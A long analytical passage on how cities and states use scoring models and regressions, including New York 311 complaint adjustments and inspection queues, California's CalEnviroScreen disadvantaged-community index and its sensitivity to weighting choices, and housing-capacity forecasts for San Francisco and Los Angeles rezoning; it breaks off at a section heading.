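The researchers compared three rules for distributing about 1,665 pothole repairs in 2017. The city did not adopt the rules as part of the study.

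| Allocation rule | Repairs in the poorest quarter of neighborhoods | Repairs in the richest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 311 complaints only | 413 | 401 |
| Pavement scores only | 543 | 319 |
| Complaints adjusted for reporting | 626 | 320 |

Kontokosta and Hong favor the adjusted complaints because visual inspections are slow and expensive, while 311 reports arrive daily. The adjustment multiplies each neighborhood's pothole complaints by the ratio of expected to actual street complaints. Where residents complain a tenth as much as expected, each call counts as ten, so one persistent caller can shift several repairs. The adjustment gives the poorest neighborhoods 83 more repairs than the pavement scores do, but it is unclear whether those neighborhoods need the extra repairs.

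The newest New York study, *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), combines 9.6 million complaints of 139 types with about 1 million city inspection ratings from 2021 to 2023. The researchers trained a graph neural network to predict both inspection ratings and how likely residents were to report a problem at a given rating. This type of machine-learning model can use connections between places, here neighboring census tracts. The study used only inspections not prompted by complaints, such as block-by-block checks for rats and the street survey that covers each street about once a year.

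The study's predictions correlated with actual ratings 5.3 times as strongly as predictions from complaints alone. Among tracts with the same rating, residents complained more in those that were denser, richer, older, whiter or better educated. This is the broadest evidence so far that the pattern in the tree data extends to other problems. But the ratings cover only five of the 139 problem types, so predictions for the rest are extrapolations. The study also assumes that inspections are unbiased, although Chicago's restaurant citations show that results can depend heavily on the inspector.

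Cities may eventually get such measurements more cheaply. Data-Smart City Solutions describes a comparison of 311 reports with computer-vision scans of streets, which detect damage whether or not anyone reports it. But a scan records a single moment and does not show which problems residents care about.

### From a report to an inspection

When someone in New York reports a problem with a tree, a forester visits and rates the risk, and the department uses the rating to schedule a maintenance crew. Before the visit, the department knows little more than the category the caller chose. Liu and Garg (2024) report in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* that inspectors work from a dashboard that sorts requests by category and then by age. Inspectors don't always follow this order. From 2019 to 2023, they inspected 29 percent of hazards after a more recently reported one in the same borough.

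Sorting by age makes residents wait longer for inspections in neighborhoods where problems are reported later, because the department measures age from the date of the report. If branches fall on the same day in two neighborhoods, and residents report one after 5 days and the other after 20, the second enters the queue as if it had fallen 15 days later.

Differences in how quickly the city responds add to this. Liu and colleagues estimated that the median time from occurrence to resolution for the highest-risk incidents was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such incidents quickly but the city resolved them slowly, so a campaign to encourage 311 calls would do little there.

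The researchers proposed three changes: ranking requests by when the problem probably began, giving more staff to areas with slow reporting, and sending inspectors to those areas without waiting for a call. Under the first change, a new report from an area with a 20-day reporting delay would go ahead of a 10-day-old report from an area with a 5-day delay, because the problems would be an estimated 20 and 15 days old. According to the paper, the estimates were informing operations, but the department was only "actively considering" these three changes. The later description of a dashboard sorted by category and age does not show that the department had adopted the first change.

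### Response-time targets

New York also publishes target response times for each kind of request. The Parks Department's targets are 8 days for illegal tree damage and 14 days for hazards, although it considers hazards more urgent and usually inspects them sooner. It misses the targets for many requests and never inspects some.

Liu and Garg asked which targets the department could actually meet, and how it should divide its inspectors among the boroughs to meet them. They defined the cost of a request as

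priority × (share inspected × median wait in days + share not inspected × 100).

The objective depends heavily on the decision to count a missed inspection as a wait of 100 days. Hazards have a priority of 10 and pruning requests a priority of 4. Suppose a borough inspects half its pruning requests, with a median wait of 10 days. The objective for those requests is 4 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100), or 220. Halving the wait would reduce it only to 210, while inspecting 60 percent of requests would reduce it to 184.

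They measured efficiency by the total cost of all requests, and fairness by the gap between the best and worst boroughs within each category. Using 75,076 requests from 2019, they simulated thousands of ways to divide the work. One balanced plan reduced the total cost by 19 percent and the gap between boroughs by 55 percent compared with what the department had done. On requests from 2022, which they had not used in the search, the same plan reduced them by 33 and 50 percent. The fairest plan they found had a total cost about 13 percent higher than the most efficient one, but a gap 48 percent smaller. Much of the unfairness in the old arrangement apparently came from poor allocation, which the city could reduce without choosing between efficiency and fairness.

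The optimized plans inspected about 90 percent of hazards or more, but in many boroughs they dropped up to 80 or 90 percent of low-priority requests such as pruning, a loss that the headline figures do not show. Residents whose requests were dropped might not call again. Liu and Garg suggest that officials who dislike this result change the objective and accept longer waits elsewhere.

These costs also count delay only from the time of the report. If both neighborhoods in the earlier example got an inspection 8 days after the first call, the gap would be zero by this measure, but one branch would have been on the ground for 13 days and the other for 28. Problems that nobody reports don't count. Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to the calculation, but they leave them out of their main results.

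All of these gains come from simulations. The researchers presented their findings to the department in 2024, and staff helped set the priorities. But a revised version of the paper, which cites work from 2026, reports that the department had neither finished redesigning its targets nor incorporated the results.

### A 2026 proposal to sort complaints automatically

*Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal for the Department of Buildings, which handles complaints about boilers, elevators, scaffolds and similar hazards. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the highest numerical reward. The actions include inspecting at once, deferring a complaint and grouping it with others. The reward combines speed, cost, keeping homes habitable, and equal treatment of richer and poorer areas.

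On 167,379 boiler records, the better of two programs caught 98.7 percent of defects, but it flagged more than a third of all records, and 22 percent of those flagged had defects. On elevators, the researchers' version of the department's current rule earned a better reward than either program. When the reward included equal treatment, one program came close to parity between income groups, but throughput fell by 4 to 7 percent.

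That parity is doubtful evidence of equal service for equal need. Aldridge and colleagues adjust for under-reporting by estimating the chance that residents report a problem as 1 minus the share of complaints that are duplicates. This reverses the logic of the tree study. Suppose two areas each send 100 complaints, with 50 duplicates in the first and 10 in the second. The formula gives reporting rates of 50 and 90 percent, which imply 200 incidents in the first area and about 111 in the second. But if the incidents stayed open equally long, the many duplicates in the first area suggest that people there report more readily. A city that used this correction could send extra inspectors to the neighborhoods that already complain the most.

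The paper elsewhere lists correcting for under-reporting as its highest-priority extension, so it is unclear whether the published results include the formula. The department has not used the system to route complaints. Aldridge and colleagues tested it on past records and in simulations, and call the results prototypes. They argue against using the housing-complaint models without a live trial because the models failed on 2020 data held out of training.

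## California's map of disadvantaged communities: how scoring choices move money

California's CalEnviroScreen index combines 23 measures, from diesel soot to unemployment, into a single score for each of about 9,100 census tracts. The highest-scoring tracts get priority for part of the state's climate spending. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) first published the index in 2013. Version 5.0, released on July 1, 2026, is now in force.

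State scientists chose CalEnviroScreen's indicators, weights and formula by hand rather than training a model to predict an outcome. Machine learning plays only a small part, in a random forest that uses satellite and weather data to help estimate one indicator, fine-particle pollution. The case is still relevant to learned models because the state uses the score in the same way, to rank places and divide money by rank. It also shows how hard a score is to check without a label, since no test comparable to the digs in Flint can establish whether a tract is really disadvantaged.

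### The law behind the ranking

California makes large polluters obtain allowances for their greenhouse gas emissions, and the state's share of the money from auctioning allowances goes into a climate fund. A 2012 law, Senate Bill 535, reserves part of the fund for "disadvantaged communities", and a 2016 law set the current minimum at 25 percent. At least another 10 percent must go to low-income communities and households, half of it to those outside a disadvantaged community but within half a mile of one.

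The laws let the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), OEHHA's parent agency, decide how many communities qualify. CalEPA must hold at least one public workshop, but its decision is exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure. Since 2014 it has set the cutoff at the top 25 percent of CalEnviroScreen scores.

CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) defends the 25 percent cutoff by comparing it with rates of hardship in the state. About 15 percent of adults lack a high school diploma, 21 percent of households spend more than half their income on housing, 22 percent have trouble affording food, and 35 percent of residents are poor or nearly poor. These figures support a cutoff of 20 or 30 percent about as well as one of 25 percent. CalEPA also argues that a much broader definition would spread the money too thinly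 to do much good.

The top-scoring quarter of tracts holds 24.8 percent of Californians, so the guaranteed 25 percent of the fund gives them only about as much per person as everyone else. They get more only if agencies spend more there than the law requires.

Disadvantaged communities have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015, according to CalMatters (2026). Other programs also use CalEnviroScreen's ranking. A Bay Area air-quality grant that helped distribute 300 air purifiers in San Francisco gave preference to projects in places such as those in the top 30 percent.

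### From 23 indicators to one score

The calculation starts by turning each indicator into a percentile, the percentage of tracts with a lower value. A tract at the 90th percentile for asthma has a higher rate of emergency visits than 90 percent of the others. OEHHA then averages the percentiles within four components:

- exposures, such as ozone, traffic and pesticides (8 indicators)
- environmental effects, such as cleanup sites and landfills (6)
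- sensitive populations, measured by asthma, heart attacks, diabetes and low birth weight (4)
- socioeconomic factors, such as poverty and housing costs (5)

The next step combines the components in pairs:

pollution = (exposures + ½ × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5

population = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2.

Environmental effects get half weight because people who live near a contaminated site may not come into contact with the contamination. OEHHA divides each result by the highest value in the state and multiplies by 10, so both run from 0 to 10. The final score is the product of the two, with a maximum of 100.

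*CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) works through the score for a tract in Parlier, a farm town near Fresno. The tract's drinking water and pesticide use rank among the worst in the state, but its traffic is light. It averages 64.57 on exposures and 40.96 on environmental effects. Environmental effects count half as much, so its pollution figure is (64.57 + 20.48) ÷ 1.5, or 56.70. Dividing that by the state maximum of 82.39 and multiplying by 10 gives 6.88. The population figure, scaled the same way, is 8.78. The tract's score is 6.88 × 8.78, or 60.41, which puts it in the top 5 percent.

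An indicator's weight also depends on how many indicators are in its component. Diabetes makes up one eighth of the population figure because it is one of four health indicators, while poverty makes up one tenth because it is one of five socioeconomic ones. Version 4.0 had three health indicators. When OEHHA added diabetes, asthma's weight fell from one sixth to one eighth, although nobody had decided that asthma mattered less.

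### Two tracts at the line

The main outside test of the index is *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Its preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), examines version 4.0 in detail and includes a pair of tracts with almost equal scores.

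Tract A has a pollution score of 9.2 and a population score of 4.3. Tract B has scores of 6.5 and 6.1. Multiplying the two scores gives 39.56 for A and 39.65 for B. The cutoff fell between these results, so only B qualified.

The gap is so small that, under the version 5.0 formula, a rise of one percentile point in A's asthma ranking would bring its score to 39.68 and put it ahead of B. If the state averaged the two figures instead of multiplying them, A would lead by 6.75 to 6.30 with no change in its air, water or residents.

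Multiplying the two figures favors places that are fairly high on both over places that are very high on only one. August and colleagues defend this with evidence that poverty and ill health make pollution more harmful. In one study of older women, the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50 percent stronger in poorer neighborhoods. They add that emergency planners commonly calculate risk as threat times vulnerability.

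This is a good argument for letting vulnerability amplify pollution, but it doesn't establish how large the amplification should be. A 50 percent stronger effect would justify multiplying the harm by about 1.5. In CalEnviroScreen, a tract with a population score of 8 gets twice the total score of an equally polluted tract with a population score of 4, and a tract with a population score of 0 would score zero overall, however dirty its air.

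The use of percentiles is also open to dispute, because they rank tracts without showing how far apart they are. For the typical indicator, Huynh and colleagues found that the 80th percentile was 0.6 standard deviations above the 60th, while the 99th was 2.6 above the 80th. The index treats these gaps as almost the same size, so extreme pollution adds little extra to a tract's score. OEHHA accepts this because it trusts its data more for ranking tracts than for measuring exact amounts. It also wants the index to identify places with many burdens rather than one very severe burden.

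### How many tracts depend on these choices

Huynh and colleagues rebuilt the index from its documentation and matched every official designation. They then tried standardized values (distances from the average, measured in standard deviations) instead of percentiles, averaging instead of multiplication, and extra health measures. They always kept the top 25 percent of tracts, so adding one tract meant removing another.

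| Change to the method | Share of all tracts that gain or lose designation |
|---|---|
| Finer-grained data for the socioeconomic indicators | 1.9% |
| Standardized values instead of percentiles | 5.3% |
| Leaving out one of the four components | 7.4% to 16.9% |
| At least one of the tested combinations of scaling, aggregation and health measures | 16.1% |

The last figure, the study's headline result, amounts to about 1,290 of the 8,035 tracts then on the map. It counts every tract that changed status under any of the combinations, so a single revision would change far fewer. But the researchers tried only a limited set of alternatives, and they think the true figure is higher.

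The uncertainty is greatest near the cutoff, where a change in rank can change whether a tract qualifies. A tract at the cutoff, the 75th percentile, could move across a range of 44 percentile ranks depending on the method, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. The Parlier tract would therefore probably qualify under almost any reasonable formula, while the status of tracts like A and B depends largely on the formula. August and colleagues likewise write that the results are most useful for identifying communities that score highly.

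The 16.1 percent is more worrying if the alternative scoring choices are as good as the current ones. Someone convinced by the evidence that vulnerability amplifies the harm from pollution would not consider averaging an equally good method. But even that person would have no obvious reason to measure illness by emergency visits rather than a health survey, and that choice also affects designations.

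Equal weights inside a component don't give the indicators equal influence either. Education, poverty and several other indicators tend to rise and fall together, so they reinforce one another, while pesticide use follows a different pattern. When one designated and one undesignated tract are picked at random, ranking them by education alone puts the designated tract higher 91 percent of the time. Ranking them by pesticide use does so 52 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

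### Which groups gain and lose

Huynh and colleagues combined several of their changes into one alternative index that used standardized values, averaging and a wider set of health measures. It designated more tracts with many people of color living in poverty, but fewer tracts with many people of color overall. More data would not settle which result is fairer, because that depends on what the money is for.

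Some effects of changing the score are hard to foresee. Adding kidney disease and cancer, both plausible signs of vulnerability to pollution, would cause some tracts with large Black populations to lose their designation. Each new health measure reduces how much low birth weight counts, and low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants. Cancer also disproportionately affects Black residents, but to a lesser degree, so adding it does not make up the difference.

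The asthma indicator has a problem similar to under-reporting in 311 data. It counts emergency room visits, but some immigrant groups use emergency rooms less or come from countries where asthma is rarer, though they may have other lung diseases. When the researchers measured respiratory health with survey estimates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease instead, more tracts with at least 30 percent foreign-born residents qualified.

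The index has no indicator for race or ethnicity, as the Center for Progressive Reform notes, so all of these effects come from measures of health, income and pollution.

### The effect of designation on funding

Huynh and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing tracts just above and just below the 75th percentile cutoff. These tracts are much alike except that only those above the cutoff qualify for designation, so a sudden jump in funding there is probably an effect of designation. Comparing average funding across all designated and undesignated tracts would not isolate that effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

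They estimated that designation increased a tract's funding by 104 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 145 percent. Across 2,007 tracts, that came to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million per tract. They also estimated that 400 tracts that would have qualified under their alternative index missed out on $632 million. Because the fund is limited, most of this money moved from one place to another.

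The jump in funding at the cutoff is fairly convincing, and it remained when the researchers varied the statistical method. The dollar total is less certain. It assumes that designation matters as much for the highest-scoring tracts as for borderline ones, though very poor tracts might attract other grants anyway. Some state records listed spending only by legislative district, and the researchers assigned the reserved part of that money to the priority tracts in each district, which may have affected the size of the gap.

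### Manipulation and how to limit it

With this much money at stake, an official could choose a method because of the results it would give. To measure how much this could change the map, Huynh and colleagues used a computer to search for the scaling, aggregation, health measures and weights that would most help or hurt a political party. They assigned each tract to the party that held its state assembly seat. For the party with fewer designated tracts, these choices could raise the number by 39 percent or cut it by 34 percent.

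There is no evidence that anyone has done this. The search could also give one indicator nine times the weight of another, which would be hard to explain at a public workshop. A more realistic danger is that officials with several defensible options tend to choose the one that favors places they care about, perhaps without noticing.

The remedy the researchers tested most fully is to designate any tract that qualifies under at least one of several versions of the index. CalEPA already did something like this in 2022, when it kept tracts that had qualified under the previous version. By the researchers' measure, this made designations 40.7 percent less sensitive to the choice of method. Adding their alternative index as a third version would bring the reduction to 71 percent and increase the number of designated tracts by 10 percent.

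Other proposals would make the funding cutoff less abrupt. With tiered funding, a tract at the 74th percentile would get slightly less than one at the 76th, instead of getting nothing from the reserved share. A lottery weighted by score and uncertainty would give both tracts nearly the same chance of funding. The researchers also recommended an outside committee of experts and community leaders to catch ethical problems the agency missed.

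August and colleagues, writing for OEHHA, concede that the index is sensitive to which indicators they use and how they combine the data, and they acknowledge the concern that this could exclude vulnerable communities or invite political manipulation. They reply that public input, transparency and reproducible methods shape the index, and that continuing engagement helps prevent misuse. This reply addresses manipulation better than sensitivity. Transparency can expose a suspicious weight, but it doesn't help a tract that loses its disadvantaged status because the agency chose in good faith between two sound methods.

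Huynh has since gone further, telling CalMatters that composite scores are "exploratory tools" that governments should not use to make decisions. An OEHHA spokesperson replied that the model is transparent, fair and broadly applicable, and that it follows recommendations from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

### What public comment has changed

The best argument for a fixed, public formula is that outsiders can find its mistakes. Huynh and colleagues reproduced the scores to eight decimal places, which they could not have done with a vendor's secret model. Residents with no training in statistics can also look up their own tract and ask why a factory is missing.

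In early 2026, residents of Bayview-Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighborhood beside a contaminated former shipyard, similarly objected that the draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 gave one tract implausibly low values for diesel pollution and hazardous waste. OEHHA found that it had left out some diesel sources and that a wrong address had kept a large producer of hazardous waste off the tract's record. It corrected both errors, according to its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), and fixed data on fine particles and cleanup sites in response to other comments.

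Comments have influenced the index from the start. *Encoding Justice with Data*, a 2026 review of such tools, reports that they affected which indicators OEHHA included and how it grouped them. Public workshops on the revision that became version 3.0 began in September 2016, according to Streetsblog SF's *State Updates Measure of What Makes a Community Disadvantaged* (2016). *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis*, by the regional planning agencies MTC/ABAG, reports that the number of Bay Area tracts above the line rose from 56 in the draft of that version to 105 in the final one, but does not explain why. For version 5.0, OEHHA worked with eight community groups before publishing a draft, and as a result added indicators for diabetes and for small sources of toxic air pollution, such as gas stations and oil wells.

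Comments have also led the state to qualify some communities regardless of their score. Tribes do not have to give the state much of the data the index uses, and tribal representatives complained that the gaps shut tribes out of climate funding. In 2022, CalEPA designated all land controlled by federally recognized tribes as disadvantaged.

OEHHA has been much less willing to change the formula. It told commenters that new weights or a new structure were "not feasible" for version 5.0 and would need longer study. In 2027 it will start evaluating climate data for a possible version 6.0, and it has promised to consider weights as part of that work. The City of San Francisco (2026) complained that only four of its thirteen environmental justice communities had disadvantaged status.

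Correcting data can also hurt places whose own conditions haven't changed, because every score is relative to the rest of the state. Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin fell from above the line in the draft to below it in the final version. OEHHA attributed the changes between the two versions to newer data and corrections, and called the effect on the Bay Area slight.

A falling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a neighborhood has become cleaner, and August and colleagues warn against using the index to measure trends. The Hunters Point tract's score fell sharply between versions 4.0 and 5.0 while its population doubled. OEHHA thinks wealthier people moved into new housing there, which lowered the population score without improving life for longtime residents. Statewide, 183 tracts moved by more than 30 percentile points between the two versions. The online map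 now flags sharp changes and includes advice to look at local data as well.

CalEPA dealt with much of this instability through the allocation rule. Its final September 2026 designation covers 2,259 tracts with top scores and 9 that have too little population data for a score but very high pollution, according to OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities*. It also keeps 436 tracts that overlap with places eligible under version 4.0. Together these make up almost 30 percent of the state's tracts, before counting tribal lands. If the reserved money stayed the same, keeping the older tracts would reduce the average amount per tract by about 16 percent, but communities with projects under way don't lose eligibility because of a revision.

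This protection covers only places that have qualified before. The Bay Area Legislative Caucus (2026), a group of state lawmakers, asked for more ways to qualify. Brightline Defense, a San Francisco advocacy group, proposed extending the cutoff to the top 35 percent and including tracts within half a mile of a top-scoring one. The final categories and tract counts were the same as in CalEPA's July proposal.

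### The federal screening tool

The federal government tried a different definition. In 2022 the White House Council on Environmental Quality released the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool to support President Biden's goal of directing 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal programs to disadvantaged communities. The tool used separate thresholds rather than one combined score. A tract generally qualified if it was at or above the 90th percentile nationally for at least one burden, such as flood risk or asthma, and at or above the 65th for its share of low-income residents.

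Under this rule, a poor tract with one extreme problem could qualify even if it did well on everything else. California's averaging tends to leave out tracts like this. But under the rule, a tract at the 89th percentile for ten burdens could fail to qualify. Disputes also shifted from weights to dozens of separate cutoffs.

Like California's index, the federal tool did not use race as a criterion, though one of its housing indicators drew on the 1930s lending maps that marked many Black neighborhoods as bad risks. Critics argued that leaving race out would hide some of the inequality the program was meant to address. The administration expected a race-neutral tool to have a better chance of surviving in court.

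In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the federal tool, and its website went offline within days. California's designation is required by statute, so a new governor could change the formula but would need the legislature to abolish the requirement.

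## Rezoning in San Francisco and Los Angeles: predicting what new rules will build

Anyone can check a housing forecast by counting the homes that are later built, whereas no outcome can show whether California has picked the right disadvantaged communities. In 2025, San Francisco's planners calculated that a rezoning called the Family Zoning Plan would create realistic capacity for at least 36,200 more homes by 2031. The city's chief economist expected the same plan to add between 8,504 and 14,646 homes over twenty years.

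The planners produced their figure to meet a legal requirement. Every eight years California forecasts how much housing each region needs, and each city receives a share as its target. The city must then adopt a plan, called the housing element, showing that its zoning has room for that many homes, or else rezone. San Francisco's target is about 82,000 homes for 2023–2031, and Los Angeles's is 456,643 for 2021–2029, more than five times its previous target. *California's Strengthened Housing Element Law* (Monkkonen, Manville and colleagues, 2023) reports that in this round, for the first time in the system's 50-year history, the state set targets higher than many cities' existing zoned capacity.

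Cities used to assume that every suitable site on their lists would be developed, as the *RHNA Audit Background Paper* (2021) explains. A 2017 law, AB 1397, requires them to justify how much housing each site could realistically yield, given existing buildings, leases, past redevelopment and the market. A city that fails to comply can lose state funding and much of its control over what developers build.

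### From capacity to expected homes

Capacity is the number of homes the rules would allow if every owner built as much as possible. Suppose a city rezones 1,000 parcels so that each could add 20 homes. The added capacity is 20,000 homes. If each parcel has a 3 percent chance of redevelopment during the planning period, the city can expect about 30 parcels to be redeveloped, adding about 600 homes.

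The chance that a parcel will get new homes is low because a project has to be profitable and the owner has to want to build or sell. In Los Angeles, only about 0.2 percent of parcels received permits for new homes each year from 2010 to 2020, according to Romem's *Technical Summary of Econometric Approach to Estimating Housing Element Site Capacity*.

Both cities estimated these chances with regressions. Like Chicago's restaurant model, the regressions use past outcomes to score each case but are not machine learning in the narrow sense. They predict what owners will do under a plan people have drawn, unlike AI systems that draw land-use plans.

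The San Francisco Office of Economic Analysis' *Family Zoning Plan* (2025) describes a two-step model. The first step is a logistic regression that predicts whether a parcel will produce housing in a given year. Its data, from 2004 to 2024, contain nearly 3.4 million parcel-years but only 422 projects. The estimated chance rises with height limits, looser limits on the number of homes, and housing prices. It falls with construction costs and the size of the existing building, and is lower for parcels with historic status.

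The second step estimates how many homes a project would contain, using 383 past projects of more than ten homes. Under rules that don't cap the number of homes, each 1,000 square feet of allowed floor space yields about 0.425 homes. A 10,000-square-foot parcel with a 65-foot height limit has room for about 6.5 stories, or 65,000 square feet of floor space, which gives about 28 homes. The economists multiplied each parcel's estimated number of homes by its chance of being developed within 20 years, then added up the results. They did this for both the old and new rules, and the difference is the forecast effect of the rezoning.

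### San Francisco's competing estimates

The Family Zoning Plan covers about 92,000 parcels, mostly in the northern and western neighborhoods. It allows more homes on more than three quarters of them without changing their height limits, and it raises the limits on busy streets. The San Francisco Planning Department's *A Factsheet on Rezoning Capacity Calculations* describes three ways of estimating the plan's realistic capacity, and Switzky and Chen (2025) give the arithmetic in *San Francisco Family Zoning Program*.

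The citywide method starts from the 90,000 homes the city approved from 2005 to 2023. Adding the remaining capacity of 313,000 homes gives a total capacity of 403,000, so the city approved 22 percent of its capacity in 19 years. The planners rounded this to 1 percent a year, or 5 percent over the remaining five years, and applied it to the 780,000 homes of capacity that the plan would add, which gives 39,000 homes. Without the rounding, the estimate would be almost 46,000.

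For the "soft sites" method, the planners looked for parcels that seemed ready for development, such as parcels that had no homes and whose buildings used less than 30 percent of the allowed space. They counted 70 percent of the capacity on these sites and 2 percent on eligible sites with existing homes. The third method used UrbanSim software to test whether a project on each parcel would be profitable, then discounted the total because many owners won't build even when they could profit. Because subsidies pay for most affordable homes, the planners used this method only for moderate- and higher-income housing, which has a target of 16,000 homes.

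| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Homes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citywide method | Approvals at the past rate per unit of capacity | 5 years | 39,000 |
| Soft sites | Capacity on likely sites, after fixed discounts | To 2031 | 40,000–64,000 |
| Financial feasibility | Profitable projects, after fixed discounts | To 2031 | 19,000–47,000 |
| Chief economist | Expected construction | 20 years | 8,504–14,646 |

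The periods differ, so the gap is wider than it looks. *City Economist Report* (2025), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, scaled the economist's higher figure down to the 2031 deadline and got about 4,000 homes. Even that may be too many, because the high-growth scenario starts from today's low prices and assumes they recover over several years.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how likely owners are to build. The citywide method assumes that owners will use the same share of capacity even if capacity grows. The plan would raise unused capacity from 313,000 to nearly 1.1 million, so the method predicts that approvals will more than triple. The extra 39,000 approvals alone would average 7,800 a year, compared with about 4,700 a year in the period the planners took as their guide. But rezoning does not supply the buyers, lenders and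 construction crews that developers also need.

The soft-sites method depends on the 70 percent figure. In the economist's model, the average chance of development over twenty years is no higher than 2.6 percent for any type of zoning, even with rapid growth. Those averages include many poor sites that the planners left out, which explains some of the difference. On lots zoned for single houses, the economist's figure is 0.2 to 0.4 percent over twenty years, compared with the planners' figure of 2 percent by 2031 for eligible sites with homes.

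The planners' past rate also includes the boom of the 2010s. After inflation, condominium prices have fallen 25 percent since 2019 while construction costs have risen 8 percent. The California Housing Defense Fund, which sues cities to make them allow more housing, also objects in *San Francisco's Housing Element Implementation* (2025) that much of the city's recent housing went up on vacant land or under special agreements with developers, whereas most of the newly rezoned parcels have buildings on them.

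The economist's forecast is also uncertain, probably more than the published range suggests. Both scenarios assume that construction costs rise no faster than general inflation for twenty years. In the model, a 10-point rise in the cost index, which stood at 100 in 2016, cuts the odds of development by about 63 percent. The price index would have to rise nearly 70 points to offset that. A few years of rising costs could therefore matter more than the difference between the two scenarios.

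The forecast also places 33 to 41 percent of the added homes on 239 public parcels. Whether anyone builds there depends on a few public owners, mainly the city and its school district, and past private projects are little help in predicting what they will decide. The planners left public property out of their soft-sites estimate, so the gap between the two estimates is even larger on the land that both methods count.

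### What the state and the supervisors did with the figures

The legal dispute was about whether the city only had to allow enough homes or also had to expect that enough would be built. In its housing element, San Francisco had promised a rezoning that would "reasonably account for sites' likelihood of development" using an analytical model. CalHDF argued that the economist's model was such a model, that it showed the plan falling far short, and that the city could face a lawsuit. The San Francisco Office of Economic Analysis wrote that its model did not replace the legal estimate of capacity. Switzky and Chen told the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, that the state would not revoke its approval if the homes went unbuilt.

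CalHDF's reading fits the promise better than a flat 70 percent does, but it would be very hard to satisfy through zoning alone. If added capacity for 780,000 homes yields about 4,000 new homes by 2031, an expected 36,200 would take roughly nine times as much capacity, enough for 7 million homes, in a city that has 406,000. Better-chosen sites would reduce that number, but probably not to a practical level. CalHDF suggested that the city could also make building more likely by cutting fees, taxes and affordable-housing requirements.

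The California Department of Housing and Community Development had already given the draft preliminary approval in a September 2025 letter, *San Francisco's 6th Cycle (2023-2031) Adopted Housing Element and Draft Rezoning Package* (2025). The department urged the city to keep exploring several methods and to adopt the most aggressive rezoning it could. When a reporter asked about the economist's lower forecast, a spokesperson referred to that letter, according to The Frisc's *SF's top economist stresses benefit of more housing* (2025).

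At a hearing on November 3, supervisors for and against the plan cited the forecast. Backers pointed to lower prices and economic growth, while Supervisor Chyanne Chen was "not that impressed" by the size of the savings. The board did not enlarge the plan to close the gap. It passed the plan 7–4, and Mayor Daniel Lurie approved it on December 12, according to Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass' *San Francisco's Family Zoning Plan*.

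Later accounts can easily blur the distinction between capacity and construction. *How San Francisco's Family Zoning Plan Got Passed* (2026), by SPUR, a policy group that campaigned for the plan, describes the plan as supporting "the development of 36,200 additional housing units by 2031."

### How Los Angeles worked out its shortfall

Los Angeles used a regression earlier in the process to estimate how much rezoning it needed. According to Abundant Housing LA's *Two Cheers for LA's Housing Element*, an early outline had made the dubious claim that the city could meet its target with little policy change. The city then worked with a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, which hired the economist Issi Romem.

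Romem's model also has two steps. It was trained on data from about 719,000 parcels, including the permits issued in 2015–2019. Its inputs include permitted density, the number of homes already on the lot, the age and use of the building, rent control, local home values and rents, and how many homes had recently been permitted in the area relative to its zoning. On held-out parcels, it predicted a total of 28,726 homes, and the actual total was 28,654. It was less precise about individual parcels. Given one parcel that received a permit and one that didn't, it ranked the permitted parcel higher about 80 percent of the time. The typical parcel had a 0.9 percent chance of a permit over the next five years, and a parcel at the 99th percentile had an 8.6 percent chance.

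Under the existing zoning, the model predicted 47,208 new homes in eight years, or 61,158 after allowing for the other benefits of a program that encourages building near transit. These totals are about a tenth and an eighth of the target.

These figures leave out many homes that would probably be built, because the law does not let a city count homes that need a zoning change or an exception. Nearly half of the homes permitted in the 2010s exceeded their parcel's limits. Adding such homes, and those on parcels outside the study, brings Romem's forecast to 119,447. That is close to the city's pace since 2017, an average of 15,000 permitted homes a year, though the model learned from some of those years.

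The city also counted other sources of housing, such as projects already proposed. The City of Los Angeles' *2021-2029 Housing Element* (2021) put the total at 230,964 homes. The target, including a safety margin, was 486,379, so the city had to make room for about 255,000 more homes through rezoning.

### Where Los Angeles put the added density

Los Angeles's housing element proposed programs that would allow up to 1.3 million more homes, some of them on land zoned for single-family houses, which makes up 74 percent of the city's residential land. The city dropped the single-family programs before it released its main rezoning ordinance for comment in 2024, according to *CHIPing In* (Barrall and Phillips, 2024). The ordinance instead offered larger density bonuses near transit and along major streets, mostly on land that already allowed apartments or shops.

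Barrall and Phillips estimated that Los Angeles's main rezoning program would add "realistic capacity" for 380,500 homes, counting only parcels with features common among redeveloped sites, such as an old building much smaller than the rules allow. They concluded that the program probably met the requirement to add capacity for 255,000 homes. But owners would have to use two thirds of the added capacity to build that many. If every parcel had the 8.6 percent chance of redevelopment that Romem found at the 99th percentile, about 33,000 homes would be expected in five years.

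The program shifted capacity toward better-off areas. Realistic capacity rose by 67 to 84 percent in neighborhoods that the state rates as having high or very high resources, and by less than 10 percent elsewhere. But nearly 60 percent of the total remained in weaker housing markets, where a city consultant had found that mixed-income projects generally don't pay.

Barrall and Phillips also used a score that runs from −1, when capacity is concentrated in lower-income neighborhoods, to 1, when it is concentrated in higher-income ones. The program raised the city's score from −0.32 to −0.21. Including single-family lots throughout the high-resource areas would have raised it to 0.05.

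### Neighborhoods with no past projects

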